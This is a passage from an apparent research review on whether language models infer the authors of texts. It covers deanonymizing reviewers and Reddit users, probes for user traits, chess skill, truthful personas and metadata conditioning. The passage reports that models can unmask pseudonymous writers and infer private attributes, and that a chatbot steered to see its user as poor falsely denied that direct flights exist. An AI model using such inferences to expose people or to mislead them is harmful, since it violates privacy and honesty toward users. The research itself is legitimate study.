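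The main difficulty is that people also like short rules, so longer rules tend to be rarer in real text. Researchers could separate length from rarity by training a small model on invented dictations in which some long, arbitrary spelling habits are common and some short rules are rare. They would then know every frequency exactly. A model that gave the short rules more weight than their share of the dictations would have a bias towards simple sources. Wurgaft and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the measurement at several points in training, since a bias that is strong early on may fade as the model sees more data.

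## Whether models can name the person who wrote a text

An author mixture can give weight to individual people as well as to kinds of people. The simplest test of whether a language model can tell individuals apart is to show it an unsigned text and ask who wrote it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) did this with 18,677 texts. Each query contained one text and a prompt asking for a name, the evidence for it and a level of confidence. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples.

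The largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities were ever public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. Other models and other kinds of text gave lower scores in most cases:

| Correct answers (%) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
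|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.4 | 48.8 | not run | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Other private reviews | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Signed public reviews | 21.4 | 15.2 | 18.8 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Language-processing papers | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 32.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 31.1 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

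Some of these figures need careful reading, because only six people wrote the other private reviews and an answer for a paper counted as correct if it named any of the coauthors. On Reddit, accuracy varied widely between users. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over a year, but for only 2% of comments by people who had not posted there at all. All the comments were at least 200 words long.

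Fable 5.2 did better on longer texts, naming the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. We would expect this if small clues add up. Suppose 100 million people might have written a text. For even odds that a particular one of them did, the text has to be about 100 million times as probable from her as from the others, which is about 27 bits of evidence. Over 500 tokens, that averages only 0.05 bits per token.

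The best models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether their answers were right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. It was underconfident overall, as its confidence averaged 17% and it was right 27% of the time. Among answers given with at least 25% confidence, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right just over half the time. DeepSeek's model gave at least 25% confidence for most of its answers, but only 7% of those were right.

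### Memory, topic and style

A model could name an author simply because it had seen the same text with a name attached. That can't explain the results on the ICML reviews. Desai and colleagues also collected the four public sets from texts that appeared after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, so Opus could not have trained on them. Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its reported knowledge cutoff is June 2026. It named the reviewer for 78% of the new reviews from the Nature family of journals, and the author of all 15 new stories by writers with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads. (Five writers produced those 15 stories.)

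A more serious alternative explanation is that the model knows who works on a topic. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that an AI-text detector had labeled human and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each problem. It named a coauthor of 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a coauthor of 76%. Much of its success on papers could therefore come from knowing the research field. For reviews, however, Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28% from the review itself.

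A review also has its own content, such as its objections and citations. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own publications, but only 17% of the others. These self-citations can't explain most of the correct answers, because few reviews contained them.

To test how much accuracy depends on style, the researchers had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus's accuracy fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on papers. Style seems to matter much more when people review others' work than when they write about their own. The rewriting may also have removed some identifying details, though, so the comparison doesn't fully separate style from content.

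The ethics approval for the ICML reviews did not cover these extra experiments, so we don't know how much of the 55% comes from style, expertise or self-citation.

The results also bear on the earlier question of who counts as the author of AI-written text. The detector labeled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-generated. No model named more than 4% of the people who had signed those 770, so whatever they contributed left little in the wording to identify them.

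### Known writers and strangers

The best predictor of success was a model's familiarity with the writer. Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus 5.5 named the author of 92% of stories by writers it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by writers it rated as unknown. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 scored 76% for reviewers with the top rating and 0% for those with the bottom one.

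On Reddit, these ratings predicted Opus's success better than how much a user had posted. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, which suggests that the ratings reflect how much of a person's writing is available online. The pattern is similar for AI authors. Opus named the exact model for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. It had had little or no chance to learn about those newer models.

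Naming an author is therefore mostly a matter of recalling people whose writing, or writing about them, was in the training data. In terms of the mixture formula, a model can name an author only if that person has a separate place in its prior. It could at best assign a stranger to a type, such as "economist who learned English as an adult". A model could infer a good deal about a stranger (see the next section) and still score zero on this test.

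Recall and inference can also work together. A reviewer of a *Nature Sustainability* paper described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 named him correctly with 27% confidence, and its explanation cited this phrase, his view of how economic growth relates to wellbeing, and his British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. If the explanation is accurate, the model used these traits to narrow down a set of researchers. It may instead have recognized him first and found reasons afterwards.

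Another experiment suggests that models store something like a profile of each familiar writer. Given only a username and the name of a forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in that user's style. In a separate query, it then tried to name the author of each comment. It named the imitated user for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. We would expect this if the same stored information supports both imitation, p(text | a), and recognition, p(a | text). But an imitation could succeed by repeating a user's favorite topic, and no human readers judged the likeness.

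Familiarity ratings don't capture everything a model has stored. More than half of Gemini 4 Argon's correct answers on Reddit were accounts it had given an average rating below 1.5. A model can evidently name an account from a comment even when it rates the username alone as unfamiliar.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, conclude that pseudonymous users can no longer rely on the effort of identifying them to protect their privacy, and deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

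### Does this happen during ordinary prediction?

*Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is unsurprising that models recognize authors, because the author's identity is the strongest predictor of what comes next. But a model could get most of that predictive benefit from recognizing the kind of writer. Knowing the writer's name helps mainly where a name appears, as in a byline or next to a forum comment.

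Desai and colleagues tested post-trained models with a prompt that asked directly for a name, and most of the models reasoned before answering. The study did not test ordinary prediction, and a model may work out who the author is only when asked.

A model can often name a writer it knows well without extended reasoning. On a sample of Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 named about 88% of very familiar users at the lowest reasoning effort and 89% at the highest. For users it knew only a little, more effort raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, named 71% of the users it knew very well. But the prompt also asked for written evidence, so Argon may have worked through some clues in its answer before it gave a name.

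Informal tests suggest that base models can name authors too. janus gave the base version of GPT-4 a comment by the pseudonymous writer gwern, followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned about 92% probability to tokens that could begin his name. For a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, the figure was 6%. The blogger Dynomight tested ten chat models on a new post of his. Only two named him, and five guessed the better-known blogger Scott Alexander. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B produced "dynomiiiiiiiiiight", a spelling he had once used on his site's subscription form. These are single examples, but completing a byline is ordinary text prediction.

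If inferring the author helps a model predict text, it should affect the model's predictions of the words in the body, not just the byline that follows. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, provide evidence of this from small language models. They had a chatbot rewrite each text in a neutral style. They then showed a model the neutral and original versions of a text by one candidate author, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measured the probability it gave to the disputed text's actual words. They attributed the disputed text to the candidate whose sample made those words most probable.

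With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method chose the right candidate for 70% to 89% of texts in three fiction datasets. With a 1-billion-parameter version, it did so for 44% to 72%. On a dataset of corporate emails, both were right less than a quarter of the time. The method does not ask the model for a name or require the candidates to appear in its training data, so the results show that a model's predictions can adapt to an individual's style from one sample. However, the prompt tells the model that the second text should follow the pattern of the first, and natural text rarely includes such an instruction.

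A stronger test would compare what a base model does with a name before a text and after it. For a predictor that treats the author consistently, Bayes' rule gives

log₂ p(text | a) − log₂ p(text) = log₂ p(a | text) − log₂ p(a)

The left side is how many bits the model's loss on the whole text falls when the author's name is at the top. The right side is how much the text raises the log probability of that name in a byline at the end. Suppose gwern writes 1 in 1,000 of the comments on a site, and one of his comments raises the probability of his name to 92%. Putting his name at the top should then cut the total loss on that comment by 9.8 bits.

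Researchers could run this test on new texts by familiar authors, with wrong names as a control. If putting the name at the top barely lowered the model's total loss on the text, the model could recognize the author but would not be using that knowledge to predict the author's words. If the reduction instead kept growing well beyond 10 bits as the text went on, the model would not be inferring the author from the text, because a name should add little once the text has revealed who is writing. The test works only if the model treats names in the two positions as equally reliable, so researchers would need to choose a format in which both positions are common.

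### How a model judges which persona wrote a passage

None of this shows how a model compares possible authors. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) studied a related judgment in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a post-trained model. He told the model to play one of 22 characters, such as a librarian, a pirate or a dragon, and summarize each of 30 news articles in one sentence. He then put the model in each role again, or left it as the ordinary Assistant, and asked whether it had written a given summary.

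Each persona was more likely than any other to claim its own summaries, with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. The more uncertain the model's predictions were when it read a persona's text as the Assistant rather than as that persona, the less often the Assistant tended to claim the text (a correlation of −0.81).

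The more distinctive of the other personas compared themselves with the Assistant rather than with the actual writer. Their claims depended on whether the text was easier to predict for them than for the Assistant. G. also tried each of the other personas as the reference point in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive personas, the Assistant was among the three best reference points out of 23.

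He suggests that the model is doing something like a likelihood-ratio test:

log p(text | current persona) − log p(text | Assistant)

A positive value favors the current persona as the author. This test compares only two candidates, the current persona and the Assistant, whereas a full author mixture would compare every candidate. Comparing only two could explain some strange mistakes, such as the pirate claiming the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97. A pirate may be far more likely than the Assistant to write the dragon's prose, even if a dragon is more likely still.

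G. calls this interpretation speculative. He measured the average uncertainty of the model's predictions, which is related to the likelihood of the actual words but not the same. Low uncertainty alone can't be the criterion, because the Assistant almost never claimed famous passages that the model could predict with near certainty. A rule based on his findings predicted the claims of personas left out of the fitting only moderately well (correlation 0.47).

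He also found signs that the model recognizes its own text and famous human authors at some of the same layers and token positions, so naming a person may involve a similar comparison. A base model has no default Assistant, so it would need a different reference point. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that base models, unlike post-trained ones, do not recognize when they are reading their own output. A base model might instead compare a particular author with writers in general, and the test with names at the top and bottom of a text would measure that comparison.

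## Whether models represent an author's traits internally

Most training text comes from people a model could never identify by name. To predict their next words, the model would instead have to infer traits such as age, education or skill. On Andreas's view, it would also represent those traits in its activations (C1) and use them to make predictions (C2).

### Inferring age, place and income from Reddit comments

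*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how well nine language models could infer eight personal attributes of 520 Reddit users from their comments. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, with 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age. It could use small clues. When a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make this unusual maneuver.

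The researchers decided which answers counted as correct by reading the same comments, and they could also see the forum names. The scores therefore measure agreement with careful human readers, who may sometimes have been wrong about the writers.

After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial anonymizer that removed places, ages, dates and organizations, GPT-4 still inferred the right location about 55% of the time. Anonymization reduced its accuracy across attributes by 41 points on the profiles that human readers had found easiest, but by only 8 points on the few hardest, which depended on indirect clues.

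GPT-4 is out of date, but other researchers can't simply repeat the test on newer models. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on a similar corpus of transcribed speech, notes that Staab and colleagues did not release the profiles because they are sensitive. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models could also infer private attributes from the online advertisements people had seen, so models don't need a person's writing to make such inferences.

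Other studies of recent models focus on their mistakes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and reports that models fabricate parts of their users' profiles. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six frontier models three texts whose style did not fit the stereotype of the writer's age, and found that the models confidently misjudged the ages.

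An ideal author mixture would make such mistakes too. Suppose adults write 90% of the formal answers on some site. A predictor that gives each of these answers a 90% chance of being by an adult is perfectly calibrated, yet it favors the wrong age group whenever the writer is a teenager. It would look badly overconfident if tested only on formal answers by teenagers. Three texts chosen for being unusual can show that models rely on stereotypes, but not whether they rely on them too much.

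### A chatbot's picture of its user

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the internals of the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 to find out whether a chatbot represents its users' traits without being asked about them. To get conversations with labeled users, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 of them, each with a simulated user assigned an age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status.

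The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. For the "reading" probes, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) after the last user message and used the activations at the final token. For the "control" probes, they added nothing and used the activations at the end of the user's message. Both kinds were at least 91% accurate on conversations not used in training.

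The researchers then used the control probes to steer the model. For each attribute, it answered 30 questions, once with its activations pushed towards one trait, such as "older adult", and once towards a contrasting one, such as "adolescent". GPT-4 judged which answer went with which trait, where guessing would be right half the time. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot normally suggested both direct and connecting flights, but when the researchers steered it towards low socioeconomic status for the user, it claimed there were no direct flights.

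Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later checked how much of the probes' accuracy a program could get from the text alone. He trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using any language model:

| Attribute | Chance | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only classifier | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
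| Gender (2 groups) | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Education (3 levels) | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status (3 levels) | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

The classifier was as accurate as the reading probes and slightly more accurate than the control probes. The imaginary users were written to display their traits, so the classifier could infer those traits from the words. As Garg concludes, the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out that Llama 2 has a model of its user. Some of the cues came from the style of the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, its accuracy for gender fell to 76%.

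The steering results are better evidence, because a text-only classifier can't explain why the chatbot changed its answers. But they don't show what the directions represent. Steering along a direction might activate the general idea of poverty without representing the user as poor, and the replies could change in much the same way.

#### Real conversations

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, showed how badly probes can fail outside artificial conversations. They trained probes on prompts with explicit cues about the user, following the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes affect chatbots' replies. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored 0.99 on prompts with such cues but only 0.43 on natural conversations. (The measure is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false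 alarms, and counts every category equally.)

Holmov and colleagues instead trained on about 50,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. The users were unlabeled, so they used the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about each user as labels. A small component compressed the model's activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and inserted them into a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. They trained the component to make the second copy give the same answers about the user. Probes on the 128 numbers scored 0.67 on natural conversations.

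The researchers also used the 128 numbers to change the model's answers. When they added a direction for a different trait, 78% of Llama's answers about that trait flipped, compared with 13% for random directions of the same size. Holmov and colleagues report that what the model infers about the user also affects what it refuses to do. When they changed the user's inferred intent, the model's refusals changed even though the request stayed the same.

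Steering one trait also flipped 37% of the answers about other traits. This could mean that the method is imprecise, but we would expect some spillover in a model of people, because traits such as education and income are correlated. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether the traits that shift together are also correlated in real users.

### The rating of a chess player

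A chess transcript avoids many of these problems. It contains only moves, so the players can't mention their age or hint at their jobs. The rules are fixed and the position after each move is known exactly, which is why *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed the game for testing what language models represent. The players still differ in skill, which affects the text because strong and weak players choose different moves in the same position. The chess site records each player's rating separately, so researchers don't need a person or another model to guess it.

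Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million games from the site Lichess. They predicted one character at a time from an alphabet of 32, and they had no information about the rules or the ratings. Karvonen then trained linear probes to tell from the activations, between turns 25 and 35, whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. (Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 2050 should score about 95% against one rated 1550.)

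The best probe on the 16-layer network was right 90.5% of the time. A probe on the same network with random parameters was right 69.3% of the time, since even a random network passes on some information about its input. Training therefore made skill much easier to read from the network. Predicting the exact rating was harder. The average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network, even though most players in the data were within a few hundred points of each other.

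The network had no post-training and was never asked about the players, so it learned to track skill only because doing so helped it predict moves. If White leaves a queen undefended, for instance, the best prediction for Black's reply depends on whether Black is likely to notice. Karvonen found that the skill probes were most accurate at the final layer, while those for the position of the pieces peaked earlier. He suggests that the network first computes the position and some candidate moves, and that its estimate of skill then affects which move it predicts. Steering along the skill direction also changed how well the network played.

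Chess openings are something like topics, though. Players of different strengths may prefer different openings, so a probe could detect the opening instead of the quality of play. A random network is a weaker control than Garg's, because a classifier trained directly on the transcripts might do much better than 69%. Researchers could train such a classifier on the opening moves alone, or compare strong and weak players who reached the same position.

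### Truthful authors as a group

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, asked how a model could learn to separate truth from falsehood when its training text has no labels for either. A model that represented each author separately would know which authors are right about vaccines, but not whether those authors are also right about the weather. Joshi and colleagues propose that authors come in groups:

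author ~ p(author | persona)

text ~ p(text | author)

Here, a persona is a cluster of authors who share a style and a tendency to be right. If such a cluster exists, a reliable statement on one subject is evidence about what the same kind of author would write about another subject.

To test this, Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, an instruction-trained model, questions from *TruthfulQA*, the collection of common misconceptions described earlier. A linear probe on Alpaca's activations for the question alone predicted whether its answer would be true, with an F1 score of about 65%. The probe did better than chance within five of the six largest subject categories, so it didn't depend only on which subjects Alpaca knew well. They think it picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. It might also have detected that a question was a trap, which would be little evidence that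 Alpaca represents a speaker's traits.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others. The answers in the two sets had no facts in common:

| Fine-tuning data | True answers, automatic judge | True answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary trivia questions | 24.4% | 15.2% |

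The trivia control shows that the gain didn't come from practice at answering questions. But many questions in *TruthfulQA* contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues admit that "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca could have improved partly by learning to disagree. On 83 questions from another collection of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 30.7%.

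These experiments can't show that a shared persona in the training data is necessary, because nobody can remove it from the web. Joshi and colleagues therefore built two small datasets of arithmetic equations. Each made-up operator had a true meaning and a false one, and each equation began with a label for its author. In one dataset, two of the authors nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each of these three was truthful about a different pair of operators, with little overlap between the pairs.

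Both worlds also had four authors who used only three of the four operators in the training data. In the world with a truthful group, the network predicted that an author who used the true meanings of those three would also use the true meaning of the fourth. In the world without one, it predicted that the same author would use the false meaning, because the most similar author in the training data did. The claim that truthfulness generalizes only when authors share a truthful persona comes from this experiment. The author labels made the network's task easier than it would be on the web, where a model has to recognize authors from their writing.

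### Information that the model does not use

Joshi and colleagues found one of the clearest examples of information that a probe can read but the output does not show. In the world with a truthful group, they trained one probe to find the true answer to an equation and another to find the false answer before the network had produced either. The probes were 92% to 100% accurate for the true answer and 79% to 96% for the false one, far above the controls. The network apparently computed both answers and then picked the one that fit the author, so a probe for the false answer would succeed even when the network was about to give the true one.

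Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, report something similar for gender. They rewrote real requests for emails and job applications to include hedges, tag questions and words such as "we", which earlier studies found more often in women's writing. Chatbots tended to reply to these requests in plainer language. Adding an instruction to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name made no difference to the replies. But a probe could read the gender of the name from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations with 72% accuracy, and the style of wording with 99%. The replies to the prompts with names appear to come from GPT-4, so the probe and reply results may be for different models.

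Steering is the usual control, but a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network. Holmov and colleagues flipped 27% of Qwen3-8B's answers by steering in random directions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) uses a stricter comparison, splitting texts by the same kind of author into random halves and steering along the difference between the halves' average activations. This direction reflects ordinary variation between texts and is unrelated to the trait, so a trait direction should have a clearly larger effect than this one.

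### Topic and wording that stand in for the author

A probe for an author's age could succeed by detecting mentions of school. Laubrock's study shows how to guard against such shortcuts and how much can still go wrong. He tested whether models represent a text's author as human or AI, using German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Each human text had AI-written counterparts on the same subject. Laubrock kept each human text and its counterparts together in either the training data or the test data, so the probe could not succeed by recognizing a subject.

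Given a random human text and a random AI text, a typical probe scored the AI text higher about 83% of the time for chat messages, 97% for newspaper segments and over 99% for textbook summaries. Guessing would give 50%. But classifiers that only counted words did as well or better. When Laubrock applied a probe trained on newspapers to chat messages in Gemma models, it scored the AI text higher only about 37% of the time. The features that marked newspaper text as AI-written evidently marked chat messages as human. Probes trained on chat messages did better than chance on newspapers, but not by much.

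Garg suggests reporting how much of the available room above a text-only classifier a probe covers:

share = (probe − text-only classifier) ÷ (best possible score − text-only classifier)

Perfect accuracy usually counts as the best possible score. For the dashboard's gender probe, the share is (0.94 − 0.92) ÷ (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but with so little room for improvement, a few lucky guesses could account for it. Garg contrasts this with a published probe for whether statements are true. Researchers trained it on statements that compare numbers and tested it on Spanish–English translations. It was 97% accurate, while a text-only classifier trained on the same statements was 49% accurate, so the share is 94%. None of the author or user probes above has passed a test this demanding.

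*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) derived directions for personality traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct from first-person answers to invented scenarios, then applied them to lines spoken by 256 film characters. Although the lines contained almost no words for the traits, the resulting profiles agreed moderately with the reference profiles (a median correlation of 0.33 over all traits). However, a model might recognize a line from *The Godfather* and recall what people write about Michael Corleone. Using lines from unpublished scripts would avoid this problem.

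Clusters in a model's activations can be just as misleading as probes. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that written profiles of users formed neat groups in a model's activations, but the groups reflected how the profiles were worded rather than the users' tastes. When the researchers labeled 1,500 users by the genre they had reviewed most, the groups matched the genres no better than chance.

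### Users of a chatbot and authors of a text

Chen et al. and Holmov et al. studied post-trained models, which can use a user's traits to tailor their replies. A base model reading a forum post would instead use the author's traits to predict what that author will write next. The same direction might serve both purposes, but neither study tested whether steering changed how a model would continue the user's own message. Both measured the models' answers and replies.

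It may also be hard to tell whose trait a probe has found. A letter has a writer, an addressee and perhaps people it describes, and each has an age. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) dealt with a similar problem by training probes to estimate beliefs from the perspective of a particular agent in the text. Researchers could do the same for traits, using letters from old people to young people and from young people to old people. They would also have to probe more than one token, because a probe on the last token could miss the trait. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced inferences about users through individual neurons and found that the model does not store them at a fixed position.

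Post-training can also change what a model does with information it already had. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the same prompts. Probes separated human from AI text well in all the models, but many of their direct answers were no better than chance. Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. Qwen3-8B, for example, ranked the AI text as more likely to be AI-written in about 40% of pairs of newspaper segments before post-training and 24% after. When asked whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, several base models answered badly, although a probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. On this task, post-training instead corrected the answers.

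A small amount of training data can determine how a model uses its information about an author. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of whether a human or an AI wrote a news article. The labeled judgments improved the model's answers on newspapers and textbooks but reversed them on chat messages. What a chatbot says about an author is therefore a poor guide to what its base model represents.

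The traits that people have names for may also not be the ones that matter most for prediction. *Personality Latents* (2026) fits a set of numbers to each person's writing and uses them to adapt a language model to that person without changing the model itself. Probes predicted four standard personality traits from these numbers only moderately well. The best probe was for "thinking" versus "feeling", and given one person of each type, it ranked them correctly 74% of the time. None of the ten main ways these numbers varied between people was significantly related to any of the four traits.

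Karvonen's network comes closest to a direct test, because it was trained only to predict text by real people. Researchers could run the equivalent test on a base language model, using unpublished essays on assigned subjects by writers whose ages are on record. They would train a probe for age on some subjects, test it on others, and compare it with a text-only classifier trained in the same way. Then they would steer the model along the probe's direction partway through an essay. If C2 is true for age, the model's predictions for the rest of the essay should shift towards the words of the other age group, even on subjects that weren't used to train the probe.

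## Whether models infer the source, date and purpose of a text

The words "The capital of Australia is" probably lead to "Canberra" in a geography textbook, to a list of four cities in a multiple-choice exam, and quite possibly to the letter "A" in a thread of jokes, even if the same person wrote all three. The date matters too. A web page from 2005 would name Taipei 101 as the world's tallest building, while a page from 2015 would name the Burj Khalifa.

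A text may state its source, date or purpose, for example in a web address or headline, or the model may have to infer these from the wording. Only inference supports the view that predicting text involves working out its hidden causes, because any competent predictor will use information stated in the input.

### Web addresses in front of documents

Stating a document's source lowers an ideal predictor's loss only slightly. By the earlier bound, having to infer a website that supplies one document in 10,000 adds at most about 13 bits to the loss on a whole document, or 0.013 bits per token on a 1,000-token page. Any larger benefit would have to come from the label helping a network to learn.

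Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, looked for such a benefit in models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without them.

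The labels improved average results at all four model sizes. After 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with labels averaged 56.7% on ten standard tasks, compared with 55.7% for the one trained without them. The model without labels needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. However, the model trained with labels was very slightly worse at predicting unlabeled documents, as measured by its loss.

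Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well, so the network evidently needed only a marker of which documents came from the same site, not the site's name. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave almost the same result, so grouping documents by content may help as much as grouping them by source.

At test time, the researchers could also name a source in the prompt. They compared a trivia site with 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, on questions without worked examples:

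| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

Gao and colleagues also made up a suitable web address for each of the ten tasks, such as factquizmaster.com. These addresses raised the labeled model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and the unlabeled model's from 55.7% to 55.8%. All of these results show sensitivity to a stated source, though with the made-up addresses the model had to infer from the name what kind of site it would be.

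### When a model no longer has to infer the source

If the source always appears before a document in training, a model does not need to infer it. When Gao and colleagues kept these source labels throughout training, the model averaged only 50.3% on prompts without them. It may have come to depend on the labels, or the unfamiliar format may have lowered its performance.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) examined this with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* Each of their grammars builds a sequence in five steps, replacing every symbol with two or three new ones at each step. Each step has two possible sets of rules, which makes 32 grammars. A label lists the rule sets used to build a sequence. They trained networks with labels for none, one, three or all five of the steps, and showed these labels on only half of the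 training sequences.

In the mixture formula, the label *j* takes the place of the author. Labeled sequences train the network to predict how each grammar continues a text, p(next | j, text), but not to infer the grammar from the text, p(j | text).

Probes on the activations suggested that the ability to infer the grammar had suffered. After five symbols, networks trained with three or five labels carried almost no readable information about the grammar, while the network trained without labels did. By 50 or 100 symbols, the gap had largely closed. Higuchi and colleagues also gave the networks unlabeled openings and measured how often they completed them grammatically:

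| Labels in training | 5-symbol opening | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| First step | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| First three steps | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five steps | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Labels for several steps made results much worse with the shortest openings. Partial labels helped a little with longer openings, but labels for all five steps had no clear benefit at any length.

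On unlabeled sequences, however, the four networks' losses differed by at most 0.0005 at each of the five positions the researchers checked. Higuchi and colleagues explain that labels make a network worse at inferring the grammar but better at using it, so the two effects cancel out. But the effects would have to cancel almost exactly, even after five symbols, where the completions failed. The labeled networks' problem may therefore lie partly in continuing from their own output.

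The network trained without labels is the best evidence here that ordinary prediction leads a model to infer a hidden source, because a probe could still decode the grammar from its activations. But a grammar is a much simpler source than a website.

### Learning which sources to trust

A source's label can also affect how much a model learns from a document. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, on made-up aliases for famous people. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random string that played the part of a source. Training had two stages:

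1. The model read definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers (xyz was a queen), and definitions with the other tag never did.
2. The model read definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions about them.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases, counting every new definition as correct. The model answered more accurately when the definition had the reliable tag, a difference they call "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked directly for the person's name, and it disappeared when the tags had not predicted accuracy in the first stage. The second stage did not reward the model for treating the tags differently.

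The team found the same effect in Llama 2, in the larger GPT-Neo models and in an image classifier, but the results for T5, another language model, were unclear. On the direct questions about names, the model did even better with definitions that had a third tag it had never seen, which doesn't fit the idea that it had learned to trust the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result.

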